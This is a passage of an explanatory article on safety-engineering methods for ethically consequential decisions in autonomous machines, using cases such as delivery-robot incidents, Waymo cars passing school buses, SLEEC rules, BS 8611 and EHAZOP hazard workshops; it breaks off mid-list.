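# Redundant safeguards for ethically consequential decisions in autonomous cyber-physical systems

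## Autonomous machines, hazards and barriers

An autonomous cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery robot or uncrewed ship, whose software senses, decides and acts on the physical world without a person choosing each action. Its ethically consequential decisions are those, made by the machine or fixed in advance by its designers, that affect people's safety, rights, dignity or fair treatment. Software that chooses continually will sometimes choose badly, so designers add redundant safeguards to keep one bad choice from hurting someone. The idea and most of its vocabulary come from safety engineering, which is applied to aircraft, chemical plants and railway signals. The vocabulary fits ethical problems fairly well, though a few terms need broader definitions.

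### One turn of the loop

*A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Khargonekar and Sampath) describes cyber-physical systems as integrating control, computing, communications, sensors and actuators (the motors, brakes and valves that move things) with a physical system. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) includes surgical robots and the smart electricity grid in this category, alongside self-driving cars. Not all such systems are autonomous, since a surgeon may steer a surgical robot from start to finish. In an autonomous system, software decides how the actuators respond to what the sensors detect.

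Suppose a pavement delivery robot reaches a road crossing. Its camera records an image, and software identifies the traffic signal, the kerb and the vehicles nearby. The software then predicts where those vehicles will be over the next few seconds and whether the robot has time to cross. The planner compares possible actions, such as waiting, crossing or backing away, and selects the one that scores best against the goals and limits its designers gave it. The motors carry out that action, the camera records the changed scene, and the process repeats. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, describes this arrangement as a feedback control loop, in which a controller issues control actions and feedback shows their effects.

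An error at the start of the loop carries through to the end. On 26 October 2026, a Bolt delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. According to the Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, a city bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The transport company reported up to nine injured, while *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the number as nine. Starship said the robot had misread the light, and blamed the junction's lighting after dark, a lit-up advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. If the company's explanation is right, the accident could happen without a broken part, because the robot was acting on a wrong reading of the signal.

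### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards, defines **harm** as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, a machine that humiliates a patient or blocks a wheelchair user's access to a street has not caused harm. Leveson and Thomas start from the broader concept of a "loss", which covers anything that stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose, including sensitive information or the mission itself. Ethical harm is similarly broad and includes damage to rights, dignity and fair treatment as well as to bodies.

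A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. Leveson and Thomas define it more precisely as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. A robot standing in the roadway against the light is in a hazardous state even if the street is empty and no harm results. This definition focuses on what designers can control, such as where the robot stands, rather than on the traffic around it. It also separates hazards from their causes, so "brake failure" is a possible cause of the hazard "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles". An **ethical hazard**, likewise, is a property, event or state of the system that could lead to an ethical harm.

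**Risk** combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC divide the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the chance that a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of then avoiding or limiting the harm. **Ethical risk** also includes who bears the risk. In Tallinn, the people who fell were bus passengers who had not ordered anything from the robot.

Varshney and Alemzadeh write risk as an expected cost. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and cost $c_i$, the risk is

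$$R = \sum_i p_i c_i .$$

They separate this from epistemic uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The separation is useful in practice for machines that move among people, although some decision theorists reject it and hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the range of possible outcomes is so large that training examples can cover only a small part of it. A designer's value for $p_i$ may therefore be little better than a guess, yet the sum will look as precise as one based on good data.

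The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Safety engineering therefore included a value judgment well before anyone applied it to robots that make decisions.

### Barriers, and why one is seldom enough

A **barrier** is anything that can stop a hazard from becoming a harm, or limit the harm. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the traditional picture with an exploding tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. A coating could break that chain by preventing the corrosion, a relief valve by limiting the pressure, and a wall by stopping the fragments.

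Some barriers deserve more trust than others, and ISO/IEC rank them in order of priority. Designers should first remove the hazard from the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. This order reflects experience that even well-designed guards can fail, people defeat them, and users do not always follow instructions. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of an airship, where leaving out hydrogen removes the fire hazard, whereas equipment that keeps hydrogen from igniting only controls it. Designers of a delivery robot can reduce the hazard by making the robot light and slow, but it still has to move among people, so its safety depends heavily on guards.

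Because guards can fail, designers use **redundancy**, which means providing more than one way to perform a function so that it continues if one fails. Two independent brakes are a simple example. Redundancy helps less if a single cause can disable several barriers at once, which is called a common-cause failure. In 2013, for example, a malfunctioning aircraft battery also cut power to the valves that should have cleared its smoke.

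A system is **fail-safe** if it stays safe when it fails. Varshney and Alemzadeh's examples are the electrical fuse, the safety valve on a boiler and the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train if the driver lets go. The professional body IEEE (2024) has published a standard for designing such mechanisms into autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A slow system that is unsure of its answer can pass the case to a person, but Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that when decisions take milliseconds, the only option is something like the dead man's switch. This works if stopping is safe, as it usually is for trains.

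Barriers can also cause harm. Aircraft use thrust reversers to slow down after landing, and because reversers are dangerous in flight, software blocks them until the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels hydroplaned. The software relied on weight on the wheels and the speed of their spin to detect the landing, and neither sign appeared. The pilots could not engage the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. Under the ISO/IEC guide, a measure that reduces one risk must not create another intolerable one.

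Leaving out a barrier is also a human decision. Khargonekar and Sampath describe an internal ethics complaint in which Curtis Ewbank, a senior Boeing engineer, alleged that the company had rejected a safety system for the 737 Max to keep costs down. Ewbank thought the system could have reduced risks that contributed to two fatal crashes.

### When every part works and someone is still wronged

A **machine ethical failure** is a machine action that wrongs or unjustifiably endangers someone, even if every component worked as specified. It differs from a component fault, in which a part stops working as specified, and from misuse, in which a person directs the machine to do wrong.

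Engineers already know that accidents can happen without a fault. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors on the legs signalled a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software followed those requirements, treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up.

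Delivery robots, unlike spacecraft, operate among people they can harm. At the University of Pittsburgh in 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue while a Starship delivery robot sat on the far side's curb cut, the short ramp between road and pavement. In a first-person account on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, Ackerman writes that the robot did not move when she reached the curb, with the walk signal about to end. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* explains that the robots apparently wait on the ramp before they cross. Waiting at the edge of a road is a cautious design choice, but here it blocked the only way for a wheelchair user to get out of the traffic.

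Starship disputed how serious this was. Soloff's *Ableist memes aren't funny* reports that the company reviewed the footage and concluded that Ackerman could get around the robot. If so, she may have been in less danger, but the kind of failure was much the same, because a robot that half blocks the ramp still makes a wheelchair user squeeze past it beside moving cars. *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, from Axios, quotes a report that the university resumed testing after Starship had adjusted its software, which also suggests that the robot's behaviour was at fault. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) drew on 24 interviews with officials, disabled residents, activists and companies, mainly in Pittsburgh and Seattle, and found that delivery robots and shared scooters put obstacles in disabled people's way. Ackerman co-wrote the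 study, so it is not independent of her case, but the interviews reach well beyond it.

The boundary with misuse is less clear than the definition suggests. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards caused by a poor specification or inadequate performance. It leaves component faults to a separate series of standards and excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, but it includes misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee. For example, a child who climbs onto a delivery robot is misusing it, but a designer who never considered children has still made a mistake.

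None of this requires the machine to be guilty. *Machine Ethics*, the introduction to a journal issue, goes further and calls driverless cars and medical diagnosis systems moral agents, because they will have to make choices with ethical consequences. It distinguishes implicit ethical agents, which are designed to avoid unethical outcomes, from explicit ones, which encode or learn ethics and act on it. The term "machine ethical failure" applies whether or not the machine is a moral agent. It describes what the machine did to someone, and the people who designed, sold and deployed the machine remain answerable for it.

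### The hospital robot

The following example is invented. A hospital robot is carrying urgent blood to an operating theatre when it comes upon a person lying in the corridor. It has five pieces of equipment that matter here:

- a camera, which supplies its view of the corridor;
- a planner, the capable and complex software that normally decides what the robot does (its primary controller);
- a separate checker, which examines each action the planner proposes and can block or replace it;
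- an emergency stop, which cuts the power to the wheels;
- a radio link to a control room, where a member of staff can see the camera's images and send commands.

PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that a Florida hospital already uses robots to carry specimens, medications and equipment.

If the robot stops, the blood arrives late, and the patient on the operating table may be bleeding. If it drives on, it may run over a hand or a foot. Even if it steers past without contact, it may abandon someone who has collapsed and whom nobody else has noticed. The emergency stop, the most trusted barrier on most machines, protects the person on the floor from the wheels but does nothing for the patient in the theatre. Such delays are plausible. In January 2026, an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a food delivery robot in Hollywood. *Ambulance collides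 with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (CBS News, 2026) says a second ambulance had to complete the journey.

The corridor also shows how the three kinds of trouble differ.

| What goes wrong | In the corridor | Where to look for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | The camera goes dark and the robot rolls into the person | Repair or duplicate the part |
| Misuse | A member of staff orders the robot to push past the person | Limit what people can command |
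| Machine ethical failure with no fault | Every part works; the planner classes the person as an obstacle, steers around and drives on without alerting anyone | Change what counts as a good choice, and add a barrier for when the planner still gets it wrong |

The rows can overlap. A camera going dark is a fault, and a resulting collision with the person is also an ethical failure if the designers could have given the robot a way to detect the fault.

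The sections that follow each apply one step of a design process, or one part of a step, to this robot. Its core is the cycle that ISO/IEC recommend for any product: identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, reduce them, and go round again until what remains is tolerable. Ethical failures call for an extra step at the beginning, because nobody can analyse a decision they have not noticed, and for more scrutiny of the barriers at the end. The full order is:

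1. Find the decisions that have ethical consequences, including those the designers made years before the robot entered the corridor.
2. Find the hazards that could turn those decisions into harm.
3. Judge the risks, and who bears them.
4. Add barriers.
5. Test whether the barriers fail together.
6. Defend them against attackers who want to influence what the robot decides.
7. Argue, with evidence, that the barriers suffice for the use the hospital has in mind.

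## Which decisions have ethical consequences

A decision is ethically consequential when the available options would differ in how they affect someone's safety, rights, dignity or fair treatment. For the hospital robot, deciding whether to drive over someone's hand counts. Choosing between two equally long corridors can also count, for example if one of them passes a ward where patients are asleep. Whether a particular turn is ethically consequential therefore depends on where the robot makes it.

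For a designer, "affects" has to mean "could foreseeably affect". If the robot takes the left corridor and a visitor trips over it in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the choice affected the visitor's safety, but no list drawn up beforehand could have included it. Omissions also count as decisions, such as when a robot with a radio steers past a collapsed person without calling for help. If the robot has no radio, it can't make that decision, but leaving the radio out was itself a decision by the people responsible. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, similarly argue that a care robot able to recognise an unwell patient should also be able to summon help.

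### Dilemmas, routine trade-offs and design choices

In an **explicit dilemma**, every available option foreseeably harms someone or breaks a duty to them. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a self-driving car heading for a tunnel when a child runs into the road from behind a rock. The car can swerve as it brakes, and in some versions of such stories one choice kills or injures the passenger. The hospital robot also faces a dilemma if it cannot both deliver the blood on time and stay with the person on the floor.

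**Routine trade-offs** have lower stakes and come up all the time. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented one such trade-off to 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The car can stay behind and make the passenger late, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lines illegally and give the cyclist plenty of room.

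The specialists consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule. One thought that cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it, but should depart from the speed limit to match the surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would raise the risk. The researchers recruited a small sample through their own contacts and referrals, so it is weak evidence of what cyclists would accept.

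How readily to brake on uncertain evidence is another routine trade-off, and its ethical content can sit inside a single number. In a simplified model, the software gives a probability $p$ that a shape on the road is a person. The designers assign a cost $H$ to hitting a person and a cost $B$ to a needless hard stop, which can throw standing passengers to the floor. If braking would prevent the collision, driving on has an expected cost of $pH$ and braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Braking is the cheaper option when

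$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the designers treat hitting a person as 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car brakes whenever the probability $p$ that it will otherwise hit someone exceeds 1%. If they treat it as 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. An engineer who raises the threshold because passengers complain of jerky rides has lowered the value placed on a pedestrian's safety, perhaps without noticing.

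**Choices fixed at design time** include $H$ and $B$, along with where, when and among whom the machine may operate. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) points out that automation moves a decision from a driver under extreme time pressure to developers working in calm conditions. The public may therefore expect better of the developers than of the driver. One of the paper's examples is a car that keeps closer to a small car in the next lane than it would to a truck. Human drivers do this too, and it protects the people inside the automated car at the expense of those in the small one. The paper also cites Google's stated priority of not hitting unprotected road users, which is a decision about whose injuries matter most.

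The same behaviour can involve more than one kind of decision. For example, a car's lane position is a design choice when developers write the software and a routine trade-off while the car is driving.

### The dispute over trolley problems

Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated public and academic argument about self-driving cars. The model for these dilemmas is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A tram will kill five people unless a bystander switches it to another track, where it will kill one. In the modern version, a car replaces the tram and its software makes the choice. The Moral Machine experiment asked members of the public whom such a car should spare. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review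 of the field, reports that people generally preferred to spare more lives and younger lives, with significant differences between cultures.

Critics question whether the story is technically plausible. The car must have too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose whom it hits. It must also know who the potential victims are, and in 2023 the review estimated that the data-sharing needed to tell young from old was at least a decade away. This second objection weakens as the technology improves. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises a more lasting one, that extreme cases distract from ordinary ones, such as how cars should behave at a pedestrian crossing. Ordinary cases concern everyone in a city, and he argues that the city must agree on how to balance the interests of pedestrians against those of the traffic as a whole.

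A collision in Santa Monica, California, supports this view. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. In the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. But that comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The comparison therefore doesn't address whether 17 miles per hour was a suitable speed for such a street, which was a routine decision the car made before there was any emergency.

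Defenders of trolley cases reply that rare events still happen. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. That rate is hypothetical and nobody has measured it, so the figure shows only that rare cases can still occur.

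Dilemmas expose priorities that routine driving hides. If a car keeps 20 centimetres further from trucks than from small cars, nobody on the road is likely to notice. But if someone asks its designers which of the two vehicles it should hit when it must hit one, they have to say whose safety comes first, and their answer ought to be consistent with the car's lane position. Dilemmas are therefore useful as test questions for a design, but they are a poor guide to where most of the machine's ethical decisions occur. A team that considered only dilemmas would probably have missed the following case.

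### The stopped school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Other states have similar laws. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta, Georgia, beside a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and continued down the other side. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October.

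Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, not a broken part, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road, overriding the rule that protects children getting on and off the bus.

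The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo had already updated between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the vehicles no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The case also involved a choice about where and when the machine may operate. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to the company, Topka (2025) mentions 19 incidents listed by the district and asks whether Waymo had stopped operating at those times or planned to. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and would not suspend service. That decision exposed the children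 boarding the buses to risk, and they had no say in it.

The incidents continued, and by late January 2026 Austin had documented 23 and Atlanta nine, Blad reports. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated one from 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car's priorities may well have been right, but it acted on false information.

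Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The company may be right, but Menon and Alexander's point about calm conditions applies here. A wrong priority in software goes out to thousands of cars, unlike one driver's hurried mistake at a stop arm. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

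### Listing the decisions

A design team can look for such decisions on paper by asking, for each control action the machine can perform, whom it affects and whether a reasonable person in their position could object. If so, the team writes a rule. Workshops that use guide words to prompt ideas can extend the search to hazards. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method, in which engineers list what each component can do, and users, carers, lawyers and others then discuss which principles each capability could serve or threaten. An infrared motion sensor, for instance, raises fewer privacy concerns than a camera doing the same job.

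For the hospital robot, the first few lines of such a list might look like this.

| Control action | Who is affected | Reasonable objection | First draft of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the corridor | The patient in the theatre; anyone behind the robot | The blood is late; a bed cannot get past | Deliver urgent blood within five minutes |
| Steer around a person on the floor | That person | "It left me there" | Stop and call staff |
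| Send camera images to the control room | Anyone in view | Strangers can see a patient half dressed | Send images only when the robot needs help |
| Drive down an empty corridor by day | Nobody nearby | None | None needed |

The third row is easy to miss, because sending an image moves nothing. The fourth would change at night, outside a ward.

### SLEEC rules and their exceptions

First drafts of rules nearly always need exceptions. Townsend and colleagues devised the **SLEEC rule**, a format that records a default and any number of exceptions as "unless" clauses. It is named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it draws on.

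One example is a robot that helps people dress. By default, it opens the curtains when the user tells it to, which respects the user's autonomy. Since the user may be undressed, its designers add an exception for that case, in which the robot refuses and explains why. But a refusal could badly upset someone, so they add another exception. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. Each exception resolves one conflict but may create another, so the designers have to check the rule again after every change.

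Here is a rule of this kind for the hospital robot, along with a second one for its cargo.

Under Rule 1, when the robot detects a person on the floor, it stops, calls the control room within ten seconds and stays until staff arrive. If staff are already with the person, it passes slowly unless one of them tells it to wait. Under Rule 2, when the robot is carrying urgent blood, it delivers the blood to the theatre within five minutes unless the theatre has cancelled the request.

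Each rule is sensible alone, but they can conflict. Suppose the robot finds someone on the floor two minutes into its run, and the nearest nurse is four minutes away. Rule 1 keeps the robot in the corridor until minute six, but rule 2 requires it to be at the theatre by minute five, so no software can obey both.

The hospital could let the robot leave once the control room confirms that help is on its way, which protects the patient in the theatre but leaves the person on the floor alone for a few minutes. Or it could send a porter to collect the blood from the robot, which would help both people but requires a porter to be free. A programmer should not have to settle this alone. Writing the rules down lets surgeons, nurses and patients see the conflict and argue about it beforehand.

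Calinescu and colleagues translate the rules for a home-care robot into a formal language, then run a program that searches for such conflicts automatically. One rule required the robot to call emergency support after a fall, unless the user refused, in which case calls were banned for several minutes. Another required it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a user fell and refused help, and the alarm then went off, the first rule could forbid the call that the second required. Cutting the ban to one minute resolved the conflict, because the ban then always ends before the alarm's deadline.

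A second tool, which checks all the rules together, found a more serious problem. The robot would never have called if the user was unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot agree and the robot would have treated silence as refusal. To fix this, the robot had to be given a new ability to check whether the user can respond, for example by asking.

Waymo's remedy in effect adds a missing exception to a rule. A car that is holding up a priority vehicle moves on, unless that vehicle is a school bus with its signals on. The incident of 12 January shows that this exception works only if the car has correct information about whether the signals are on.

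*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses SLEEC rules as constraints that software enforces while the machine runs. The rules govern how the machine responds to particular circumstances, not its overall goals, so a team cannot rely on them to correct a bad goal.

In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) criticise fixing rules in advance. They distinguish hard ethics, the limits set by law and safety requirements, from soft ethics, the choices within those limits on which decent people differ. Soft preferences vary between people and change over time, so they want machines to learn and negotiate them during operation. This is attractive for matters such as how a care robot addresses its user, but harder to accept when the user is lying on the floor and may be unable to negotiate. Calinescu and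 colleagues also want more adaptable rules, but they think how to keep the guarantees established before deployment is an unsolved problem.

### From values to requirements

Before a team can write rules, somebody has to decide which values the rules should serve. IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021, sets out a process for doing this. The organisation first describes how and where people will use the system, and identifies everyone it could affect, including people who will never operate it. The team then gathers the values at stake by asking questions from several ethical traditions: what benefits and harms will follow, how the system might affect people's character, and what duties are involved. The team ranks these values, and the organisation's leaders must endorse the ranking.

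Next, the team translates each value into one or more "ethical value requirements", and these into system requirements that engineers can build and test. For the hospital robot, the value might be dignity. The ethical requirement could be that only people who need to see a patient on the floor do so, and the system requirement that the robot sends images only to the control room and deletes them within an hour. The team records which value each requirement serves, so that a later engineer who wants to keep the images for a week can see why the limit was set.

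IEEE 7000 prescribes a process and leaves the choice of values to those who follow it. Two hospitals could both comply while ranking privacy and speed in opposite orders.

### Where to draw the line

One objection to any such list is that every decision has some ethical effect. Each trip the hospital robot makes uses electricity, creates noise and takes up floor space that somebody else might want. If these effects count, the definition excludes no decisions.

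Designers therefore need a threshold and must justify where they set it. Townsend and colleagues grade the effects of a rule as high, moderate or low in severity, and stop refining when further work would add nothing relevant. This gives a team a stopping point, but does not determine whether noise outside a ward at night is a low or a moderate effect. The patients are better placed to judge that than the robot's manufacturer.

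The threshold is harder to set when a system repeats the same decision many times. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's 2025 investigation notice. If we assume, for illustration, that they passed a cyclist every 20 miles, they did so 100,000 times a week. Passing ten centimetres too close may be trivial once, but the same software setting governs all 100,000 passes, so it makes more sense to apply the threshold to the setting than to each pass.

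The threshold is also an ethically consequential decision by definition, because it is a choice fixed at design time that affects people. This is a reason to record where the threshold is set, who agreed to it and which decisions fell below it. A team could easily have classed "do not hold up buses" as traffic courtesy. If the team had recorded that judgment, its engineers would at least have known where to look when the cars began to drive past children.

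## Finding ethical hazards

After listing a machine's decisions, a design team has to look for the ethical hazards that could turn those decisions into harm. Many of these are also safety hazards, meaning they could injure someone or damage property or the environment.

MammoBot, a two-armed robot being developed at the University of York, shows how a safety hazard can also be an ethical one. It is meant to support patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays, because the radiation prevents staff from holding them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which the radiographer checks that the patient agrees before moving the robot to the next position. If the arms moved before the patient agreed, they could hurt her, so early movement is a safety hazard. They would also be moving her body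 without her consent, which would wrong her even if it caused no pain.

Deception by a care robot can be an ethical hazard without being a safety hazard, so an analysis limited to injuries would miss it. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) examines Ari, a humanoid robot that can assist people at home, and notes that users might wrongly expect its cameras to be behind its "eyes". If a user turns the robot's face to the wall before undressing, and a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording, the design has deceived the user, although every component works and nobody is in physical danger.

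An ethical hazard can later become a safety hazard. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review, notes that robots may make people less dependent on others but more dependent on technology, which causes serious difficulty when a robot malfunctions. For example, someone who relies on a robot for medicine reminders may stop keeping track of the doses. They then lose some independence while the robot works and may miss a dose when it breaks.

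### What BS 8611 lists

The British standards body BSI published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) call it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. BS 8611 defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise "psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". BSI (2023) also treats physical hazards as ethical hazards, but leaves the details of physical safety to other standards.

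The first edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of privacy, addiction to the robot, loss of trust, loss of jobs, and people's tendency to treat robots as human. A trade article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), describes a four-page table that lists a risk, a mitigation and a way to check the mitigation for each hazard. In one row, the hazard is that a robot trusts a human inappropriately, and the risk is "malign or inadequate human control". For example, the hospital robot might obey a visitor who wanders into the control room and orders it to drive on.

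The guide also includes a general principle that a robot should pose no higher ethical risk than a person doing the same thing. A porter who found someone on the floor would normally call for help, so a robot that drives past without doing so fails this test. The principle is less useful for judging the robot's camera, because porters do not film the corridors they walk through. Manufacturers cannot claim to comply with BS 8611, because it contains only guidance, not requirements.

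BS 8611 lists hazards but does not give a process for finding them. The 2016 edition gives some advice on identification, such as considering which groups of people or animals a robot is likely to affect, and BSI revised its hazard table in 2023 to help users identify risks. But *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the revised edition still doesn't describe how to carry out the search. A team can check each hazard in the table against its robot. This is quick and should catch the familiar hazards, but it is unlikely to reveal one that the table omits.

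Designers also have less outside pressure to look for ethical hazards than for safety hazards, and teams that do look tend to improvise. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, observe that the law requires designers to show that they have dealt adequately with safety hazards, but not with ethical ones.

### Assessing a toy bear

Ethical risk assessment follows the ordinary cycle of finding hazards, judging risks and reducing them, but it covers a wider range of harms.

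Winfield and Winkle demonstrate this on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear. It recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It can also crawl, and it connects to the internet for its conversation software. Parents can use it as a child minder by watching, listening and speaking through it from another room.

The assessment found 13 hazards: two physical, five psychological, three related to privacy and security, and three environmental. Several led to design changes. A child might play with the bear obsessively and neglect the family, so the bear could announce that it needs to sleep. To keep the child from believing that the bear has feelings for her, the designers would prevent it from saying things like "I like you".

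The child-minder function was harder to fix. A child who cannot tell when her parents are listening may confide a secret that she would never have told them. She may also tell the bear something she wants her parents to know but is too embarrassed to tell them, when nobody is listening. Using the parents' own voices in child-minder mode would help. But parents might come to rely on the bear to look after the child, and Winfield and Winkle considered this serious enough to suggest removing the function altogether, which would also solve the child's problem.

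Five of the 13 hazards, including weak security and the lack of a data log for investigating accidents, were not on the BS 8611 list. The list was a useful start, but the assessors had to add to it even for a fairly simple toy.

In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues repeated the exercise on Purrble, a commercially sold plush animal. Its vibrating "heartbeat" slows when a child strokes the toy, and children are meant to calm themselves by calming it. Purrble has no network connection and collects no data, so the team found no privacy or security hazards. But a child could become so dependent on the toy that losing it causes the anxiety it was supposed to relieve. Other children might also treat it as a sign of mental illness and bully its owner.

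These harms come from how families and classmates react to the toy, and the team reports that BS 8611 alone would not easily have revealed them. It credits their discovery to its 11 members' range of experience, from psychology to AI. Two members had published the research behind Purrble, so the team knew the toy well but was not entirely independent of it.

*Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot* (McGinn, Scott and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence that a second assessment method can lead to further protective measures. The researchers studied a robot in the radiology department of a European hospital. They first used an ethics canvas, a worksheet for thinking through how a technology affects people, and listed 49 likely effects on the people concerned, 11 ways in which failure or misuse could disrupt the service, and eight protective measures. They then carried out an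 assessment based on BS 8611, which identified nine risks that were highly likely to occur and led to eight more measures. The same people did both assessments, so some of the later measures may have come from thinking about the robot for longer.

### EHAZOP and its guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is a long-established way to help engineers imagine hazards. A team combines standard guide words with parts of a design and discusses the results. In a chemical plant, combining "more" with "pressure" leads to the question "What if there is more pressure in this pipe than intended?"

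EHAZOP, or ethical HAZOP, applies the same idea to what users expect of a robot. It works as follows:

1. The organisers describe the robot in plain language, for example in a short story about someone using it, so that people without technical training can take part.
2. The group chooses one of the robot's functions, a feature of its physical design, or how much autonomy it has in performing a function. It can also combine these.
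3. The group applies one of eight guide words. MORE and LESS concern the amount of something, and EARLY and LATE its timing. OPPOSITE and DIFFERENT mean that the robot does something other than what the user expects. IN ADDITION means that it does something extra, and NEVER that it fails to do what the user expects.
4. The group discusses whether the resulting "what if?" could wrong someone.
5. It records the hazard with the scenario that led to it, then moves on to another word or function.

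The group skips combinations that make no sense. The 2024 study by Menon and colleagues recommends letting the discussion move freely between guide words, because one hazard often suggests another.

In that study, Ari offered to set up a video call with a relative if it detected that the user might be lonely. The group applied the word MORE by asking what would happen if Ari did this more than the user expected, and this word alone yielded seven hazards. The user might object to Ari's watching their face at all, and constant offers would break their concentration. After a longer discussion, the group identified a less obvious possibility, that a user whom the robot keeps treating as lonely might begin to doubt their own feelings.

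The 2025 study by Menon and colleagues reports two EHAZOP workshops, one with five adult researchers and Ari, the other with 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 and Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot. Both groups considered the same three functions:

- reminding the user to take medicine;
- offering a video call when the user seems lonely;
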